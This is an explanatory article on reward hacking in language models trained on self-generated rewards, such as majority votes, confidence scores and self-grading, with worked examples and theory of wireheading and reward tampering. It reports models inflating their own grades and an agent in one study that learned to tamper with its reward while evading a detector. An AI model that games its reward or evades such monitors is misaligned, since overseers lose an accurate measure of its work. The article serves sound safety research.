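# Reward hacking when a model generates its own reward

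## What it means for a model to produce its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training a large language model on a large amount of text, developers use reinforcement learning mostly to improve its mathematics, programming and other multi-step reasoning. The score, or reward, normally comes from outside the model, either from a known correct answer or from tests that show whether a program works. Since about 2025, several research groups have let the model supply the reward instead, for example by treating its most frequent answer as correct.

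Training a model on a reward it generates itself often improves the model at first. With more training, the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a mathematical model of this pattern. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program raises its measured score without achieving what the score's designers wanted it to measure.

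### The training loop

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a response, software draws one token after another from these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

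Many of the experiments on self-generated rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close relative of it. One training step goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples a group of $G$ responses to each from the current policy. Each of these responses is a rollout.
2. A scoring rule gives every rollout a reward $r_i$, often just 1 or 0.
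3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own. What remains is the advantage, $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$. It is positive for rollouts that scored above their group's average and negative for those that scored below it.
4. The trainer changes the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative one less probable. In symbols, $\theta$ moves along the sum of $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over all rollouts and all prompts in the batch.

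Then the loop starts again, with fresh rollouts from the changed policy.

The original recipe also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping that division. One reason to drop it, given in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that it can make updates unstable on very easy or very hard prompts, where nearly all the rewards are the same and the standard deviation is small. With or without the division, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put their share at 44 percent for groups of eight on a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems.

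Trainers often use two methods to limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how much an update can improve the training objective by shifting any token's probability. A penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) helps keep the policy close to the starting model.

Step 4 matters for what can go wrong later because what the model learns from one problem also changes its answers to others. The update is a single sum over the whole batch, and all prompts share the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) uses 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so 4,096 responses contribute to each update.

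### Rewards from an external check

The loop runs the same way wherever the numbers in step 2 come from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) they come from an external check. A small program extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a reference answer, the gold label:

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } y_i \text{ matches the gold label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

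In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the check is a test suite for code and a proof checker for formal mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, the name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. RLVR maximises the probability that the check accepts a response. Because a check may accept a wrong response, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines correctness as a separate quantity. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets its rewards from a second model that developers train on people's preferences between responses.

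One reason to have a model produce its own reward is that a good external check takes a lot of work. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in mathematics an expert has to write or confirm the solutions, and in programming somebody has to build thorough tests and a safe place to run the code. The problem is worse for software agents that work through a whole code base. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that good test suites rarely exist for these agents and that each attempt is long.

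The other reason is that nobody knows the answers to some questions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable labels become harder to get as models reach or pass the level of human experts in a field. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that having people judge a model's work directly also becomes more expensive as chains of reasoning get longer, and that on problems near the limit of what experts can solve, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

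The evidence does not directly support the second reason, because experiments can only measure accuracy on problems whose answers somebody already knows. Studies therefore test self-generated rewards where they are least needed, and any conclusion about questions beyond human knowledge is an extrapolation.

A model produces its own reward when the trainer computes the reward from the model's outputs, probabilities or judgments. He et al. distinguish intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own outputs or internal state, from external rewards that also need no human labels. For example, a model can be rewarded for correctly predicting the next stretch of an existing text. That reward is external because the text, which nobody labelled, provides the check.

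### Three families of self-generated reward

**Agreement.** The policy answers the same question many times, and the trainer treats the most common final answer as correct. That answer, $\hat a$, is a pseudo-label. Write $a(y_i)$ for the final answer in rollout $y_i$. The majority-vote reward is then

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y_i) = \hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this rule. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote, then trained on 32 of them. The "majority" may be only a plurality because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the most frequent answer wins even with less than half the votes.

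Other versions replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. In EMPO, which He and colleagues list among the methods related to majority voting, the trainer clusters responses by meaning and gives each one a reward equal to its cluster's share of the group. All such rules require some way to tell that two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but much harder for computer programs, because two programs that do the same thing can look different.

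Using agreement between a model's answers as a reward assumes that independent attempts will reach the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. This assumption fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

**Certainty.** A certainty reward needs no vote, since the trainer reads it off the token probabilities. Let $p_t$ be the policy's distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at position $t$ of a response with $|y|$ tokens. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty, the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

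$$r_{\text{SC}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

In their method, Intuitor, this number simply takes the place of the external reward in the GRPO loop. A second option is negative token entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$r_{\text{TE}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v\in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

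A toy vocabulary of four tokens illustrates how self-certainty and negative entropy behave as rewards. If all four tokens have probability 0.25, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is at its maximum of 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one token has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, self-certainty rises to 0.43 and entropy falls to 0.94. At 0.97 and 0.01, self-certainty is 2.08 and entropy is 0.17. Both rewards increase as the distribution gets more peaked. Negative entropy can't exceed zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit and keeps growing as the unlikely tokens get less likely, even when one token already has nearly all the probability.

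A third option is the probability of the response itself, $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$, or the average of its logarithm, $\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$. This reward depends on which tokens the policy drew. Jin and colleagues point out that the first two formulas use only the distribution at any given position. The raw product also strongly favors short responses. If every token has probability 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37, and one of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00004. Averaging the logarithms removes that particular effect.

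To justify treating confidence as a sign of correctness, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to be less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems. Those findings come from models that had not yet been trained to look confident, and training on the reward may change the correlation.

The simplest rule is **self-judgment**, $r_i = g_i$, where $g_i$ is the grade that the policy, or a copy of it, gives to response $y_i$. The model is then a self-judge. Its grade counts as a self-generated reward only if the reward depends on it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) compares two conditions with identical prompts. The model grades itself in both, but the reward follows the ground truth in the first and is the grade itself in the second. Only the second setup rewards the policy for inflating its grades.

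Some systems combine the two kinds of reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains models to reason about sound, using a copy of the policy to compare $K$ reasoning paths in pairs. Each path's self-critique reward is its average result against the $K-1$ others. The system weights this reward and adds it to an ordinary outcome reward. The outcome reward keeps accuracy in the objective, and the self-critique reward distinguishes between paths with the same outcome reward.

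None of these formulas includes the correct answer. The policy can raise an agreement reward by answering more uniformly, and a certainty reward by concentrating its probabilities. When it judges its own answers, it only has to give them higher grades. Of the three, this is closest to what AI safety researchers call wireheading, which means gaining reward by controlling how it is measured.

### Eight answers to one problem

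Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and its final answers are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7. The correct answer is 15. If the reward is 1 for matching the correct answer and 0 otherwise, two attempts earn a reward and the group average is 0.25. If a majority vote supplies the label instead, the pseudo-label is 12, so the four attempts that answered 12 earn the reward and the average rises to 0.5.

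| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward, gold label | Advantage, gold label | Reward, majority vote | Advantage, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

When the gold label determines the reward, training reinforces the two rollouts that correctly answered 15 and weakens the other six. If the majority vote replaces the gold label, training reinforces the four rollouts that answered 12 and weakens the two correct ones as much as the ones that answered 9 and 7.

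If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the gold advantages become +1.73 and −0.58 and the majority-vote advantages become +1 and −1, with their signs unchanged. Bay and Yearick prove that with this division the update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the rewarded rollouts and that of the rest. The standard deviation is 0.43 under the gold label and 0.50 under the vote, so the update isn't scaled down when the majority is wrong. Under the vote, the update is zero only when all eight answers agree, whether they are right or wrong.

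A graded reward doesn't help with this problem either. If each rollout's reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer, the 12s get 0.5, the 15s get 0.25, and the 9 and the 7 get 0.125 each. The average is about 0.34, so the correct rollouts, the 15s, still have a small negative advantage of about −0.09.

When the wrong answers are more spread out, more of the rewards can be correct. If the eight answers are 12, 12, 15, 9, 7, 3, 20 and 31, and 15 is again correct, the pseudo-label is still wrong, but five of the eight rewards match what the gold label would have given, compared with two of eight in the first case. Zuo and colleagues use the term "lucky hit" for this effect, in which a wrong answer correctly earns nothing because it differs from a wrong pseudo-label. When they trained on problems from AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics competition, only 37 percent of the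 pseudo-labels were right at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were.

That second figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every rollout with a positive advantage is wrong, and every correct reward on that problem is a zero. In the spread-out example, the two 12s get +0.75 and the lone 15 gets −0.25. High reward accuracy means that the trainer is withholding rewards from rollouts that shouldn't get them, which has some value, but it can't teach the model the right answer to a problem whose label is wrong. If the model still gets better at that problem, the improvement must come from the other problems in the batch, through the parameters they share.

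Researchers measure a model by pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ samples, and maj@k, the share whose most common answer in $k$ samples is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which evaluators usually estimate by averaging over several samples. For the first set of eight answers, the estimate of pass@1 is 0.25. On this problem alone, pass@8 is 1 because the correct answer, 15, appears at least once, and maj@8 is 0 because the most common answer is 12.

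These measures don't always rise together. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning with a trained reward model raised maj@k but left pass@k unchanged. The paper's explanation was that training made the model answer correctly more often on problems it could already solve, without adding new abilities. A rise in pass@1 is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model can solve anything new.

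### What counts as reward hacking

In a much-cited example, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) credits the example to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The robot's designers wanted a clean room, but they measured the absence of visible mess, which is called the proxy reward. In majority-vote training, the proxy is agreement and the goal is correct reasoning.

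Skalse and colleagues formally defined hackability in 2022, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates their definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one strictly higher and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. Agreement among a model's answers is hackable by this definition. If the correct answer is 15, one policy might answer 15 on 60 percent of its tries and scatter the rest, while another always answers 12. Agreement ranks the second policy higher because its answers are all the same, but its accuracy is zero.

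The definition of hackability covers almost every proxy. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), Skalse and colleagues proved that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy, and Gupta and Joshi state the result more carefully, for proxies that aren't equivalent to the true reward. If a proxy is hackable, some bad policy scores highly on it, but training may not find that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* similarly points out that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't establish whether the trained policy does good or harm.

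Another definition, used in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed where a model can tamper with the tests that grade it, counts a response as hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This works well when cheating is the only way to get that combination, but badly when the reward comes from a vote. All four 12s in the example would count as hacks before any training, when they are just a mistake that the model repeats.

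For self-generated rewards, the better evidence comes from tracking both the proxy reward and accuracy on held-out problems during training. Researchers know the gold labels for these problems but keep them out of the reward. If both measures rise, training is working. If the proxy reward rises while accuracy stays flat, the policy is earning reward for something other than correctness, and this is even clearer if accuracy falls. Suppose the policy in the example ends up answering 12 every time. Its average reward rises from 0.5 to 1 while its accuracy on the problem falls from 0.25 to 0, so the run would look perfect from the reward curve alone.

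*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tracks such a pair of curves in experiments with faulty checks, and distinguishes a reward that a policy can exploit from one that is merely noisy. It defines random noise as independent of the question and the response once one knows whether the response is correct, while a systematic error depends on what the response looks like. A policy can therefore learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error, but it can't learn to make random noise more favourable.

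Noise in this sense does fairly little harm, at least on average. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors scale the expected advantage by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that don't. If we score the eight rollouts with the gold label and flip each reward with probability 0.2, much as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does with the results of code tests, the expected advantage of the 15s drops from +0.75 to +0.45, and that of the others shrinks from −0.25 to −0.15. Learning gets slower and more erratic, but the model still moves towards 15. By contrast, the majority vote on this problem rewards 12, and resampling can't average out that error as long as 12 remains the model's most likely answer.

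The policy also produces the wrong majority itself. It outputs 12 often, so 12 earns the reward, and the reward makes it output 12 more often. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when a reward has no independent source to check it against, the errors such a source would have exposed become systematic by construction.

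## Theory: agents that can influence how they are rewarded

Much of the theory of learners that can affect their own reward dates from 2011 to 2020. It mostly concerns idealised agents, which work out how their environment behaves and choose the action with the highest expected reward. A language model in training isn't such an agent, so the theory can establish which behaviour a reward incentivises, but not whether training will produce it.

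### Wireheading and reward hacking

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats soon pressed the button so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

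In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting count wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. A wireheading agent tampers with the measurement that determines its reward, for example by writing its own score into the judge's file. In other reward hacking, the agent leaves the measurement alone and exploits how poorly it captures the goal, as when a model pads its essays because the judge scores longer ones higher. A better measure helps with the padding, but to prevent wireheading the developer has to keep the measurement out of the agent's reach.

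Majority voting makes it hard to distinguish exploiting a poor proxy from tampering with the reward. A policy that learns to give uniform answers seems to be exploiting a proxy, since the votes are still counted correctly, but its answers also determine the label used in place of the truth.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. The environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into the one the agent receives, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent writes the box's program, $d_t$, as part of each action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows the maximum reward of 1.

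Will a reward-maximising agent do this? Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get perfect reward in every world that has no box. The first number exceeds the second when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.6 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time $P$ passes about 0.71. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The threshold rises with the reward expected from honest work, but an agent with $P = 1$ uses the box unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

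Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will also use the box. An agent whose fixed goal is defined by its observations will feed itself observations that satisfy the goal. An agent that gains from predicting its next observation will make its observations easy to predict. This second agent resembles a language model trained on a certainty reward, since both can gain by making their own data simpler. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

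Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments aren't complete proofs. The same paper also objects that knowledge-seeking is too specialised an aim to solve the problem for the agents people want to build.

### Causal paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues represent the problem with a causal influence diagram. Its nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and its arrows show causal influence. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The agent can therefore have an instrumental goal involving a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

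The incentive can exist only if there is a path, but a path doesn't prove that it exists, because an arrow only means that one variable may depend on another.

In training with gold labels, the policy's answers affect the reward but not the gold labels. In majority-vote training, the policy's answers also affect the pseudo-label, which in turn affects the reward.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, or with the feedback that trains it, from feeding the function false information, as with the delusion box. They illustrate the first with a grid in which an agent earns reward by pushing objects to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial function rewards rocks, and the agent gets the correct function only if it visits the user. It can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each type of object between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement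 learning agent that acts optimally sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its future plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from a more generous one later. This alone isn't enough, because an agent that foresees a new reward function changing its later behaviour will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its later self would still follow the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Both predictions assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The remedy also protects whatever reward function the designers supply, even a bad one.

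### Learning a reward function while acting on it

Sometimes an agent has to learn its reward function while already pursuing reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask when such an agent can steer what it learns. They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

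A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment fixes which reward function is right and the history only provides evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a distribution $\eta$ over reward functions, given the environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about environments. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over histories, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

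Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function.

If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent changes the outcome when they disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks a reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

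Riggability can make an agent act against every reward function it might have. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under both functions:

| Choice | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Score the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child asks the mother because her answer selects the generous standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this danger is general. A learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal policy is certain to lose reward under all of them.

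Unriggable processes can also go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it gets the 1 if its opponent wins. The swap leaves the odds of learning either function at one half, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

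A thought experiment shows what would prevent this. If an agent must maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If it must maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the agent must maximise the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, because anything the agent writes is no evidence of what that reward would have been.

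When the label is chosen by a vote among the current policy's answers, training can change the label by changing those answers. Taking the vote once, from the starting model before training, would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the label right. If the starting model most often answers 12 and the correct answer is 15, the label stays at 12 throughout training.

### Hidden incentives to change one's own data

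A learner can also increase its reward by changing the data it will receive later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a recommendation system that predicts users' clicks can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

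Their vocabulary is useful for testing any claim about incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Much of the theory of tampering establishes only that an incentive is present.

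To find out which algorithms reveal such an incentive, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point on the current turn but subtracts a full point on the next. Defecting every time averages −0.5 per turn, and always cooperating averages 0. They set the agent to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should defect.

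Plain REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost never learned to cooperate. Large populations often did when REINFORCE was combined with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The selection step introduced an incentive that REINFORCE alone didn't respond to. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed by cooperating in three of five runs, even without any outer selection. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperation appeared to bring an immediate reward.

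Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters could tell whether a learner was pursuing immediate or later reward because the two required opposite moves. In majority-vote training, the same move increases both, because reinforcing the most common answer raises the current reward and makes later votes more one-sided. A learner with no foresight can therefore reach the same outcome as one that plans ahead.

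### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting prove a result that applies most directly to models that grade themselves. Their setting separates the true state $s$ of the world from the observation $o$ on which the reward depends. The agent receives the *implemented reward* $\tilde R(o)$, while the designers care about the *intended reward* $R^*(s)$. A task-focused action can affect the observation only by changing the state, whereas a wireheading action affects the observation directly.

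Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The lemma assumes that there is a wireheading action $a_w$ and a number $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ such that:

1. **Manipulation.** Taking $a_w$ gives an expected implemented reward of 1, whatever the state.
2. **Task limit.** Every task-focused action gives an expected implemented reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$.
3. **Availability.** The agent can take $a_w$ in every state.

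Let $\gamma \in [0,1)$ be the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The lemma states that $Q^*(s,a_w) > Q^*(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and every task-focused action $a$.

The proof begins with a policy that takes $a_w$ at every step. It earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

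No policy can do better, since no single reward exceeds 1, so this is the optimal value in every state. An agent that takes a task-focused action first gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most the optimal value from the next step on:

$$Q^*(s,a) \le r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting this from the value of wireheading gives

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - r_{\text{task}} = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

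For a language model, Africa and Ting define an action as a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is the answer and $g$ is the grade the model gives it. The implemented reward is $\tilde R = g$, so any action $(y, 1)$ earns the maximum reward.

Suppose an honest policy has an average grade of 0.6 per round, while another policy always writes a grade of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the honest policy earns a total of 6 and the other earns 10. If the model is honest for one round and writes 1 from then on, it earns $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$. This is 0.4 less than it would earn by always writing 1, a loss equal to $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. The loss is the same if $\gamma = 0$ and the model ignores the future, so a short-sighted model still has an incentive to write 1. If honest work improves to 0.9 per round, the loss falls to 0.1, but it reaches zero only when honest work earns a grade of 1.

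### How far the lemma reaches

The lemma predicts that grades will inflate, but it doesn't predict how accuracy will change. Correct and nonsensical answers earn the same reward if both are graded 1, so the reward gives the model no incentive to keep solving problems or to stop. Any loss of accuracy must come from something else, such as random drift in the answers or side effects of updates to shared parameters.

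The assumptions also fit self-grading a little loosely. Every action in that case includes a grade, so strictly speaking no action is task-focused, and grading honestly is itself one of the model's choices. The task limit also fails on easy questions, where a model that is certainly right can honestly write 1. Neither point makes the honest policy optimal overall, because the largest available grade is still 1, but both make the result closer to a restatement of the set-up than a discovery about it.

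The lemma doesn't cover agreement or certainty rewards. A majority-vote reward depends on the other answers in the group, so a single rollout can't guarantee it. Only the policy as a whole can, and the optimum under majority vote needs a separate analysis. Self-certainty has no maximum for a wireheading action to reach, because it is unbounded.

The lemma's most important restriction is that it describes the optimal policy, while gradient descent starts from a particular model and reinforces only what that model samples. Suppose that GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, draws four rollouts whose self-assigned grades are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, so the advantages are −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2, and the next batch will tend to contain higher grades. If all four grades are 0.6, every advantage is zero and the grades stay where they are, although a grade of 1 would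 have earned more and the lemma identifies the same best action in both cases.

Whether a model can manipulate its reward also depends on how the system is designed. A model that types a number into a reward field can always type 1. If a separate copy does the grading, the model first has to find an answer that the copy overrates, and such answers may be rare or hard to sample. Africa and Ting's experiment tests the easy case, where the model can manipulate its reward by entering a single number.

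### Planning to control the reward, and drifting into it

A policy can learn to give itself a grade of 1 in two ways. It might represent the fact that its grade determines its reward and choose 1 for that reason, like Ring and Orseau's agent calculating whether the delusion box is worth using. Or it might have no such representation and write 1 only because high grades earned more reward than low ones, so repeated training updates made them more probable.

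The two policies produce identical reward curves during training, but they should behave differently if conditions change. Suppose the trainer reverses the scale so that a grade of 0 earns the highest reward. A planning model that learns of the change switches to 0 at once, while a model that drifted keeps writing 1 until further training changes its behaviour. A planner might also tamper with a reward channel it has never touched before, whereas a model that drifts can learn to tamper only after doing so in a training sample. Grade inflation during training is therefore evidence that the incentive had an effect, but not that the model planned.

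Researchers disagree about how often to expect training to produce planners. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the argument that this result depends on assumptions too narrow to apply to future, more powerful systems. It also reports the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models complicate the dispute because they learn about rewards and reinforcement learning from text before anyone trains them on a reward. A thought about reward could therefore appear early, and training could reinforce it.

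In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two movable blocks stored the reward, so an agent could change its reward by pushing the blocks. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered with the reward in 78 percent of episodes.

The experimenters then added a detector that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was high. The detector had caught all tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned about the detector only through penalties and cut-off episodes, but it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without triggering a cut-off. Reinforcement of whatever went unpunished is enough to explain this behaviour, though it may look like a plan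 to deceive the detector.

### Decoupled approval

The same paper offers a theoretical remedy that removes the incentive. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less probable based on that rating.

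The action $a$ may lead to a state $s'$ in which the feedback is corrupt. Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption adds the same amount $c_{s'}$ to the feedback whatever the question was. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

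The last term splits into a product because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so only the true approval remains. For a similar reason, adding 10 to every reward in a GRPO group doesn't change any of the advantages.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the displayed score. In ordinary training, working gets a score of 1 and tampering gets 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupling, the extra 10 appears half the time whether the supervisor is asked about working or tampering. The displayed score then averages 6 when the question is about working and 5 when it is about tampering, so training reinforces working.

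In the apple task, a policy-gradient agent that learned from approval without decoupling tampered in 18 percent of episodes. Decoupling reduced that to 6 percent, the same rate as for an agent trained on the true reward, which presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. Most of the fall from 78 percent therefore came from switching to approval, which the agent maximises one step at a time, and the rest came from decoupling. The figures average only two training runs, though Uesato and colleagues found that the approval agents varied little between runs.

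The guarantee no longer holds if tampering raises the feedback specifically for questions about tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. In the example, feedback would then average 1 for questions about working and 5 for questions about tampering, so training would again reinforce tampering. The researchers consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling can still work if the policy rarely selects self-aggrandising actions.

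A self-judge's errors are likely to depend on the answer under review. If the policy comes to prefer a certain style of wrong answer, a copy of it may also grade that style highly, and drawing another answer independently doesn't cancel that error. A majority vote for 12 has the same defect, because it raises only the score of 12. Decoupling also assumes that the supervisor's uncorrupted approval is accurate, and a model that learns only from its own judgments has no such supervisor.

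## Theory: how majority-vote training changes a model's answers

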